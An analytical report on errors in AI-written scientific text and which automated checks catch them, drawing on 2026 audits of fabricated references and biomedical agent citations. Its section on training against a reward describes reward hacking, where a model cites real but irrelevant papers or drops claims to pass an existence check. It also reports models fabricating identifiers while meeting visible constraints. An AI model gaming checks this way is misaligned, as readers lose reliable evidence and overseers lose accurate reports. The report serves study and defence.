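# Which errors in AI-generated scientific claims survive cheap automated checks

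## What the checks test and how to count the errors they miss

Large language models now write literature reviews, research reports and whole scientific papers, and some of the citations and numbers in them are wrong. Reading the sources would expose most of these errors, but according to *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), a typical paper cites dozens of works and a careful reviewer reads at most a handful of them in full. Cheap automated checks can catch some of the errors. A program can look up each reference in a database, compare a sentence with its source, test small factual statements one by one, or redo a calculation. Each check tests something narrower than whether a sentence is true, so a text can pass and still contain errors, which this report calls surviving errors.

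Human authors also make many errors when they cite sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations (statements that an author attributes to a source). It estimated that 16.9% misrepresent the source in some way and 8.0% do so seriously. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots could have written almost none of them.

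### One sentence, seven ways to be wrong

A published medical paper states that recent reviews show 32% loss to follow-up among patients who are eligible for antiretroviral treatment but have not started it. The only source it cites for this gives 23%, a figure that includes early deaths as well as patients lost to follow-up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reprint the case in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, which sorts bad citations into nine types.

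The same sentence could have failed in other ways. The cited work might not exist, which would make the reference a fabrication, or it might exist but be listed with the wrong authors, year, title or identifier (usually a DOI, a permanent code for a publication). *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by looking for the closest real publication. If that is recognisably the intended work, the details are corrupt, and if nothing comes close, the reference is a fabrication. In practice, some references are hard to classify. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine the subject of a real paper with invented authors and an altered title. Two of them carry the correct identifier of the paper they distort.

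A citation is unsupporting when the cited work is real but does not support the claim. One paper in Liu and colleagues' collection cites a study of moth pheromones for the role of organic materials in electronic devices. More often, the cited work is on the right topic but does not make the claim. For example, a survey counted how many focus groups researchers had used in 220 papers, and a later article cited it as recommending a number, though the survey made no recommendation.

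Another category is altered numbers and qualifiers, such as the 32%. Baethge and Jergas repeat another example, in which "42 patients" replaced the source's 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A wrong number is also a failure of support, but it has its own category here because different checks can find it.

A citation can be faithful to a source that is itself wrong, such as a retracted paper. Samsonau notes that a language model has no access to retraction status while it writes, so it cites a paper retracted for fraud as readily as any other.

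Last, a conclusion can go too far even when every reference and number is correct. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a statement that exaggerates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a finding. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), a study of AI systems that write papers, human raters checked 618 numbers in five finished papers and found one wrong. But they also found claims worded to cover a wider class of methods or settings than the experiments had covered. The sample is small, but it shows a sharp contrast between accurate numbers and overly broad claims.

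### What each check can detect

An existence check looks up whether a cited identifier, link or title belongs to a real work. İlter's version resolves the DOI, retrieves the title registered for it and compares that title with the cited one. If the identifiers are inconclusive, the program searches two large indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex. It counts a title similarity of at least 85% as a match and 50% to 85% as a partial match. It also distinguishes "not found" from "not checked", because a failed database query is not evidence that a paper doesn't exist. How much garbling such a check detects depends on the fields it compares. Abu Ahmad and colleagues leave out authors, year and venue because these often differ harmlessly between databases, so a real title with invented authors passes their check.

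Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the source's text. With retrieval grounding, the model writes from documents already fetched for the question, so a program can compare each statement with them. Other tools fetch the source afterwards. *RefVerifier* (2026) first confirms that a reference exists, then searches for a PDF and checks that its first page has the right title. Samsonau's tool selects the sections of the cited paper closest in meaning to the claim and passes them to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether they support it. In Samsonau's example of a typical paper, only 30 of the 50 references have full text to download, so support cannot be checked this way for the other 20.

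LLM judges do well when they are given the right passage. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with its passage, and every model scored above 89% at telling correct citations from incorrect ones (on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms). But the test was fairly easy, because annotators had made the errors by deliberate distortion, and 431 of the 949 incorrect citations had a passage with nothing in it to support the claim, which was the easiest type. The models were much worse at naming the type of error when a claim was over-generalised, scoring between 0.28 and 0.53 out of 1.

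An automated fact check splits the text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. It ignores the author's citation and searches a body of documents for each claim, then a model decides whether the documents support it. The choice of documents matters a good deal. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran two such tools, one on survey papers and one on Google results, and the scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.22). Overclaims tend to escape this check altogether because a program usually can't look up a vague or sweeping statement.

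Recalculation works on numbers that follow from other numbers, such as a total, a percentage, a p-value, or a figure that appears in both the abstract and a table. It cannot correct a 32% that should be 23% when nothing else in the sentence determines the value. It can also test the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim in the paper, the artefact that a computer runs, and the resulting verdict. If the script uses a different subset of the data than the paper describes, the verdict is correct "but about something else". A real number can also appear in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, attributes the difficulty more to establishing which entry a claim refers to than to judging whether the entry supports it.

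| Error | Existence check | Comparison with the cited source | Fact check of atomic claims | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work does not exist | Yes | Only as a missing source | No | No |
| Garbled details | If it compares those fields | No | No | No |
| Real work, off topic | No | Yes | Only if the claim is also false | No |
| On topic, claim absent | No | Yes, with the full text | Only if the claim is also false | No |
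| Altered number or qualifier | No | Yes | If its documents cover the fact | If other numbers fix the value |
| Source itself wrong | Only with a retraction list | No | If other documents contradict it | If the source's own figures clash |
| Conclusion goes too far | No | In part | Rarely | No |

These entries are upper limits. A "yes" means that the check has the information it needs, but doesn't show how often the check succeeds.

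### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch rate of a check, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real errors that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that flagged everything would have a perfect catch rate and be useless. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of them bad. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 bad references (a catch rate of 97%) and 36 of the 71 good ones (a false-alarm rate of 51%). HalluCiteChecker had a catch rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references come from a single document.

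False alarms make up a larger share of flags when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a check that catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones will flag, on average, 9.5 fabricated references and 49.5 sound ones. About five out of six flags will therefore be wrong.

Measuring a check's catch rate requires knowing which errors it missed, and one way to know is to plant the errors. *CiteAudit* (2026) made 2,500 false references by altering the titles, authors or other details of real ones. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of the false references and rejected none of 3,586 genuine ones. On references from published papers, the same model caught about 78% of 467 false ones but flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine ones. Results on planted errors may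 greatly overstate how well a check works on errors in published papers.

Collections of known fakes have a different weakness. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested its tool on 100 confirmed hallucinated citations, so it could measure the tool's catch rate but not its false-alarm rate. GPTZero's automated checker had flagged all 100 before a person confirmed them, so the set leaves out any fake that this checker missed. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive quick test go on to the definitive examination, the missed cases stay hidden and the test's sensitivity comes out too high. The remedy for citations is tedious, because people have to read a sample of those the check passed.

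### The share of all errors caught

A high catch rate for one type of error says little about the text as a whole. Let pᵢ be the rate of error type i, in errors per claim, and rᵢ the catch rate of the check for that type. If each wrong claim contains one error, then

share of all errors caught = Σ pᵢrᵢ / Σ pᵢ

In an invented example, 1,000 claims contain 10 fabricated references, 60 citations that don't support their claims and 30 wrong numbers. An existence check that catches 95% of the fabricated references and none of the other errors would catch 9.5 of the 100 errors. Catching none of the others is a simplification, but audits of biomedical research agents do find that most unsupporting citations pass. A perfect existence check would catch only 0.5 more errors, while adding a support check that caught one in ten unsupporting citations would catch six more.

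The assumption of one error per claim is nearly right for human writing. Baethge and Jergas found five studies that counted the errors in each wrong quotation, and the average was 1.15, though many other studies stopped at the first error. When a claim has more than one error, replacing a fabricated reference can leave a wrong number in the same sentence.

### Change of mix, displacement and dropped claims

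Suppose the author replaces every flagged reference with a sound one. Of the 100 errors, 90.5 remain, and 90 of those are of types that the check does not test. The share of untested types has risen from 90% to 99.4%, although the number of such errors has not changed. Any filter that works will shift the mix in this way.

Error displacement happens when optimizing against a check raises the rate of unchecked errors. For example, a model might learn to avoid fabricating references by citing real papers whether or not they support its claims. The 9.5 fabrications would then become 9.5 more citations that don't support their claims, and the text would contain as many errors as before.

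A third outcome is that the model writes less. In the last row below, it drops half its claims at random, and the check then filters the rest.

| Invented case | Claims | Fabricated references | Unsupporting citations | Wrong numbers | Unchecked errors per 1,000 claims | Unchecked share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 90% |
| Change of mix | 1,000 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 99.4% |
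| Error displacement | 1,000 | 0.5 | 69.5 | 30 | 99.5 | 99.5% |
| Dropped claims | 500 | 0.25 | 30 | 15 | 90 | 99.4% |

The share in the last column is nearly the same for all three outcomes, so a study that reports only the make-up of the surviving errors cannot show displacement. It also needs to report the number of claims and the error rate per claim, before and after. Even the rate can be slightly misleading. If the author deletes the 9.5 flagged claims instead of repairing them, the rate of unchecked errors rises from 90 to 90.9 per 1,000 remaining claims, only because there are fewer claims.

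Some scoring methods penalize models for dropping claims. Abu Ahmad and colleagues score a model's references by combining the share that are real with a coverage term, which reaches its maximum at five real references, the median across their models. A model that gives only one reference, a real one, has a perfect share but a coverage of 0.2, for a combined score of 0.33. A model can also lower its error rate per claim without correcting anything, by adding filler claims that are true and supported but do not address the question.

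### Training on a reward

Displacement becomes possible when a check influences what the model writes, rather than only filtering finished text. In training on a reward, the model writes many answers, a program or another model gives each a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from an existence check or an automated fact check. A developer can also apply milder pressure by instructing the model to pass the check.

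In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor performance on the true goal. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) applies the idea to automatic checks, where the model exploits flaws in the verification procedure and earns more reward without doing the intended task any better. Citing a real but irrelevant paper to pass a check that the paper exists would be reward hacking, and so would dropping difficult claims. Reward hacking is therefore broader than error displacement, which is one measurable form of it.

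Theory gives some reason to expect displacement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective leaves out some of the things its user values. If the optimization settles, everything left out ends at its minimum. This result assumes that all the valued things compete for the same resources, so the agent can always gain a little on its objective by giving up something the objective leaves out.

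Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply similar reasoning to AI training. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work. If a quality is worth w to the user and the evaluator rewards it at r, its weight in the agent's choices is λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ measures how far the evaluator's score drives behaviour. An unchecked quality has a weight of only (1 − λ)w, so it gets less effort than it would from an ideal agent that shared the user's priorities. This result compares the agent with an ideal one, whereas displacement is a change in the same model from before training to after. A model could therefore neglect unchecked qualities in Wang and Huang's sense and still make fewer unchecked errors than it did before training.

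Wang and Huang acknowledge that the effect also weakens when the same activity improves both a checked and an unchecked quality. Citations may well be such a case, since a model that opens a paper to confirm that it exists can also look for the claim in its text.

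## Reference lookups across the published literature

Checking whether the cited references exist takes less work than any other check on a scientific text, and in 2026 several groups did this for thousands or millions of published papers. Their estimates of how many references are fabricated differ widely. For one archive of medical papers, they differ about twentyfold. Much of the difference comes from how each program parses a reference, where it searches, and how it classifies the reference when the search fails.

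### From a line of text to a verdict

A reference checker first finds the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, year and identifier. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with GROBID, a program that extracts structured text from PDFs. Its checker then looks for the title in its record of earlier results, in a copy of the computer science index DBLP, and in Google Scholar. If none of them has the work, it tries a general web search. If that also fails, a language model parses the entry again and the search starts over, because the extraction may have garbled the title.

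The program then has to decide whether the best record it found is the cited work. Xu and colleagues compare only titles. They accept a match if the similarity is above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows for one or two different words in a long title. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, score each candidate on several fields:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

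Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap of the authors' surnames, y the agreement of the years and v the similarity of the venues (the journal or conference), each between 0 and 1. The check treats a reference as an existing work if it scores at least 0.85 and as a fabrication if it scores below 0.60. Anything in between stays unresolved. With these weights, a reference with a real title and the right year and venue but entirely invented authors scores 0.80 and stays unresolved. If half the surnames are right, it scores 0.90 and passes.

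When the researchers checked 100 of the program's labels by hand, 31 of the 32 references it had accepted were real. Of the 35 it had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 were unclear to the human checkers too.

A checker can flag a reference even when the cited work exists. The Decoder shows a CiteAudit report in which 2 of 34 references fail for faults such as a mismatched arXiv identifier and a slightly different title.

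Errors in extracting references, the first step of a lookup, can invalidate its results. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not resolve to any work, and in November withdrew the figure. The first program had read the references from PDFs, where missing spaces joined other text to valid DOIs, and it had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. Of the 939 citations it had classed as "phantoms", 652 resolved to the cited work, and none proved to be fabricated. Another 208 matched nothing in the reference lists and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

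İlter's second audit used the authors' source files instead and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Even with these files, the automatic pass put only 5 of the 13 in the categories for suspected fabrications. The other eight resembled real titles closely enough to count as partial matches, and only a manual review caught them. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts in that review and İlter went over them, but no second person checked them independently.

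### Two audits of 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured how much the share without a match had risen since the release of ChatGPT. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of medical and life science journals. Misprints and database gaps already left some references unmatched before language models existed, so only the rise counts as a sign of fabrication, and the study did not try to judge individual references.

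*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the matching rules. For each reference's title, a search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex returns the 20 most similar records. A record matches if its title differs from the reference's by at most three characters, if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, or if the differences total at most a tenth of the combined length. This matched 95.1% of references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that did not cite academic works and re-extracted badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of those.

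To estimate the excess, the researchers fitted a regression in which the chance that a reference is unmatched depends on its venue and the month, with November 2022 as the zero point. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending the trend to December gave an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

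The method also predicts the share of unmatched references that are fabricated. If ε is the excess and u is the unmatched rate before ChatGPT, the share is ε / (ε + u). Students tested this by searching the web for 100 unmatched references from each of the four sources, and the prediction fell within the margin of error for all four. This is good evidence that the excess consists of fabricated references, although with samples of 100 the margin is roughly ten percentage points either way.

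Zhao and colleagues excluded the 18.2% of references that give no title. A reference with a real title and invented authors passes their check. Their estimate applies to the whole collection, so it does not show which references are false.

The other audit, a research letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, covered about 2.5 million papers published in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). A program checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. If the cited details did not match the identifier, it searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a work as fabricated if none of them listed it, and as a reference error if the work was real but was cited with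 another work's identifier.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The proportion rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

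CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%. If that holds for the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 references are real. Topaz's team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, but there is reason to think it missed a lot. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried an identifier that belonged to something else. (Badalova and Mayr say the audit also accepted DOIs, but the same problem would apply.) Most fabrications are probably among the 28.5 million references that the audit left out.

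A comparison of the two audits supports this. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025. The restriction to identifiers probably explains most of the gap. Both estimates are probably too low, but both audits found that the rise became steep in mid-2024.

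Neither study can show what caused any particular fabrication, and some may come from paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) rather than AI. But Zhao and colleagues find that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing tend to have more fabricated references (r = 0.44).

### What moderators and reviewers let through

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references were still in papers it accepted. Journals removed an even smaller share. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

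These rates reflect how rarely people check references more than how hard fake ones are to detect. arXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists. Of the 30 reviewers who answered a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

The same team ran its checker on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published from 2020 to 2025. The checker flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month examining them. They judged 739 invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 cited real works with wrong details. Another 1,301 were sound, and 490 pointed to web pages and other non-academic sources. Overall, 1.07% of papers had at least one invalid reference. The share stayed below 1% through 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

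To see what the checker had missed, the team examined 400 references that it had passed and found no invalid ones. That result is still consistent with a true error rate as high as 0.75%, which across 2.2 million references would be about 16,000 missed errors, more than twenty times the number found.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS (a large AI conference) and at USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely hallucinated references. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in only 1.51% of NeurIPS papers over six years. Russinovich and colleagues used a tool, RefChecker, that compares authors as well as titles. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, ignoring wrong years and venues. The later date and the author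 comparison probably account for part of the difference. Some of it may be false alarms, as RefChecker performed poorly on sound references in another test.

Smaller fields show a similar timing. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 papers with fabricated references at six recent conferences on language processing, with a sharp rise in 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. Most of the references that first looked suspicious in that study were ordinary mismatches or valid variants.

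### When almost every flag is a false alarm

The last column of the table shows how likely a reference flagged by each of the five checkers is to be fabricated. It is calculated by applying the rates from Badalova and Mayr's results to a collection in which 0.39% of references are fabricated, the level Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv.

| Tool | Bad references caught | Catch rate | Good references flagged | False-alarm rate | Flags per fabricated reference found, at 0.39% |
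|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 97% | 36 of 71 | 51% | 135 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 94% | 34 of 71 | 48% | 131 |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 88% | 28 of 71 | 39% | 116 |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 73% | 53 of 71 | 75% | 263 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 55% | 20 of 71 | 28% | 133 |

Out of 10,000 references, 39 would be fabricated. RefChecker would flag about 38 of them, along with about 5,050 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flags fewer sound references, but it misses so many fabrications that a reference it flags is no more likely to be fabricated than one RefChecker flags. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than fabricated ones, so its flags did not help identify fabrications in this test.

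These rates may not hold for other papers, because the 104 references came from only three documents. When a program misreads a document's layout, it can get most of that document's references wrong at once, so these 104 are weaker evidence than references drawn from 104 different papers. Even if each reference counted as independent, RefChecker's false-alarm rate could be from 39% to 62%. The 33 problematic references also include wrong venues and faulty DOIs, which are more common than fabrications.

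The checker in the conference audit by Xu and colleagues wrongly flagged 1,791 references, or 0.08% of the total. That false-alarm rate is about 600 times lower than RefChecker's in the small test, though the two are not strictly comparable because the team had filtered out extraction errors first and its checker tests only titles. Even at this low rate, seven out of ten flags were wrong.

### References straight from a model

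Flags are far more likely to be correct on unedited model output, where fabrications are common. If half of the references were fabricated, two-thirds of RefChecker's flags would be correct despite its high false-alarm rate.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references the models gave, 50.3% had no match. The unmatched share was 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Hunyuan-A13B. People checked 400 of the unmatched references and found that 392 were invalid. The fabrication rate rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025.

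All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The prompt also asked for a fixed number of references, which encouraged models to invent some once they had run out of real ones. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the team did this through a third-party service that may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so the experiment does not test retrieval grounding.

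Zhao, Tang and Qian studied how instructions change the share of citations that the program could confirm. They put 144 questions to four models without web search, using five kinds of prompt, and obtained 17,443 citations. The highest share was 47.5%, when Claude Sonnet wrote in the style of a literature survey. When the prompt asked only for recent publications, Claude Sonnet's share fell from 38.1% to 11.9% and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%.

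At most 2.6% of the citations had a date outside the requested range, so a date check would have passed almost all of them, including a large majority of citations that the program could not match to a real work. The models met the one requirement that is easy to see, perhaps partly because training rewards them for supplying references when a user asks.

Asking a model whether a reference exists is no substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models' average accuracy was 38%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the references may have been unusually deceptive or the test may have been flawed. By contrast, LLM judges that are given the relevant passage score high.

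### Invented works inside the databases

Lookups can also make the opposite error and confirm a work that does not exist. Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) describes a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations this way, and suspects that it may not have originated with a language model.

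A checker that accepts entries known only from citations can pass a fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues accept a citation-only entry only if it has at least three citations or the quoted title appears in at least three records. This rule prevents a reference from being confirmed by its own citation alone, but a fabricated reference that several authors have copied can still pass. Zhao and colleagues also find that the share of references that exist only as citations in Google Scholar has risen steeply since 2024.

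Copying errors can spread just as far. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for AugMix, a well-known 2020 paper, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar counts 220 citations of that wrong title. They concluded that the error probably came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, where the "cite" button returns the wrong title.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found a more deliberate case by tracing names that language models invent. In *The Ghost Couple*, they asked models to make up experts and found that each model family tends to reuse certain names. Asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of 30 replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Aris Thorne in 93%. When a separate set of prompts asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23% of replies. They then searched for these names in places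 where academics post their work.

Two journal titles that appeared alongside such names led them to Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN that gives every upload a DOI. A search for the two titles returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 were attributed to journals that have no publisher and no entry in Crossref. Their listed publication dates range from 2020 to 2023, but the registry's timestamps, which uploaders cannot alter, show that 99% of the DOIs date from March and April 2026.

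The evidence that the dates and journals are false is strong, but the evidence that the authors are fictitious is less direct. Brzozowski and Chung classed all 1,655 records as having fictitious authors from the journal title and type of DOI, without investigating each person. They present the most frequent author name, Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, as confirmation because they had not searched for it. But they had taken the journal titles from papers with such authors, so the two findings are not fully independent. None of the other frequent names was one that the models they tested produced especially often.

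Whether a checker would accept these records depends on where it searches. İlter's program accepts any DOI that leads to a matching title, so it would pass a citation of one of them. A checker that searched only Semantic Scholar in May 2026 would have found none of them. Accepting the records would not technically be an error, because each one exists and can be cited, but the work itself is fake, and an existence check does not test for that.

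So far, no real papers cite the records, though the records cite real papers. Someone could still use them to raise a citation count. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a researcher who examined a 2025 conference submission with 91 citations and found that nearly all came from preprint servers, including 15 fake papers on SSRN with nonexistent authors and plagiarised text.

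### Rules at arXiv and the conferences

Organisers have begun to act on failed lookups. ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of its accepted papers and found citations of non-existent literature in more than 100 of them, as Badalova and Mayr report from the organisers' statement. The statement's title gives the remedy as "desk rejecting", or rejection by the organisers without review. arXiv has gone further, and researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban, according to a *Nature* headline that Badalova and Mayr cite.

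Edward Tian of the detection company GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that ICLR, another AI conference, has hired the company to check submissions for fabricated references during peer review. The organisers of NeurIPS have been more lenient. In a statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), they say that even if 1.1% of papers contain incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content is not necessarily invalid. For instance, an author may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

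A lookup cannot reliably distinguish that author from one who never had a source. It would also flag the 16 papers with the wrong AugMix title, whose authors may only have trusted a "cite" button. Penalties therefore require a person to examine each flag, and Xu and colleagues' sixteen assistants took about a month to examine 2,530. Running the check before submission is much cheaper. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper, and authors can correct a garbled title more easily than a conference can judge how it got there. But a clean result would not show whether the cited papers support the claims.

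## Biomedical research agents: real papers that do not support the claim

An AI agent answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19. It cited a PMID, the number that identifies a record in the medical database PubMed, but that PMID belongs to a real ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) opens with this case and notes that the figure was roughly right and that the agent named the correct trial in its text. Only the identifier was wrong, and it would pass a check that only confirms the cited record exists.

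### Checking 4,863 citations twice

OpenBioRQ contains 12,553 biomedical questions that research has not settled, drawn from papers, trial registries and the research agendas of health bodies. Jeong chose open questions so that a model could not pass by repeating the source in an answer key. The citation audit covered three agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download: Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and DeepSeek-V4. Each agent could query ten biomedical services, including PubMed and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, for up to ten rounds before answering. Their answers contained 4,863 citations.

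Jeong first looked up every identifier. The first pass overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it counted lookups that failed for technical reasons as missing records. After the correction, about 35 identifiers, or 0.7%, matched no record.

The support check used GLM-5.1 as an LLM judge. For each real citation, the judge received the claim and the cited record's title and abstract, and classified the record as supporting the claim fully, partly or not at all. Jeong calls the last group "wrong-paper" citations. They made up 15.9% of the 4,649 real citations that GLM-5.1 judged. With Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different developer, as the judge, the rate was 10.6% of 4,745.

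Those rates correspond to about 739 and 503 citations that do not support the claim. The formula for the share of all errors caught then gives 4.5% (35 of 774) for a perfect existence check using GLM-5.1's count, or 6.5% (35 of 538) using Opus's.

| Agent | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged by GLM-5.1 | Unsupporting, according to GLM-5.1 | Unsupporting, according to Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
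| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations. Weighting each agent equally would make the rate 30% with GLM-5.1 as the judge, but that average depends heavily on 97 citations from one agent. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 had almost identical results on the existence check, but Qwen3.6's rate of unsupporting citations was more than 1.5 times DeepSeek-V4's under either judge.

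### Made-up numbers that lead to real papers

Most of GLM-5.1's fabrications were trial registration numbers, which its output described as given "based on training knowledge". Trials probably stand out because PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov number their records differently. PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence and holds roughly 40 million records, so most numbers a model might make up belong to some paper. ClinicalTrials.gov has registered several hundred thousand studies, but its numbers run into the millions, so an invented one usually matches no study.

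The 0.7% therefore probably understates how often the agents invented identifiers. When an agent makes up a PMID, the audit will usually record it as a real paper that does not support the claim. The ophthalmology case may have arisen this way, since the agent had the right trial but the wrong number. The *Lancet* audit of published papers counted such mix-ups separately, as reference errors, but Jeong's audit groups them with papers that an agent chose and misread.

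The two faults need different checks. If the answer names the paper, a title comparison like İlter's can catch a wrong PMID, but it would miss a paper that the agent named correctly but misunderstood. If the answer gives only a PMID, there is no title to compare.

A program could also check whether the agent's searches returned the cited record. But the agents often answered without using any tool. On a set of 1,969 questions, DeepSeek-V4 did this for 31.3%, GLM-5.1 for 20.8% and Qwen3.6 for 19.6%. Any citation in those answers came from the model's memory, so a separate support rate for them would help show how much of the problem is faulty recall.

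Grading the answer as a whole doesn't reveal unsupporting citations either. Jeong scored each answer against a fixed checklist, which included items requiring the agent to back particular claims with real evidence. Among 879 answers with audited citations, Jeong found no detectable link between having an unsupporting citation and meeting that requirement (risk ratio 1.07, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.31). Of the answers that met it despite an unsupporting citation, 73% also contained a citation that did support its claim, so a reader who checked only that citation would have no reason to suspect the other.

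### How firm is the 15.9%?

The two judges agreed fairly well on which of 118 citations did not support their claims, with a Cohen's κ of 0.755 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also ranked the three agents in the same order.

GLM-5.1 judged its own citations as well as those of the other two agents, which could have biased the scores in its favour. It gave itself by far the worst score, so any bias was too weak to change the ranking. Compared with Opus, it judged the other two agents more strictly and itself more leniently, but the difference in its own score comes from about eight citations, too few to establish a bias.

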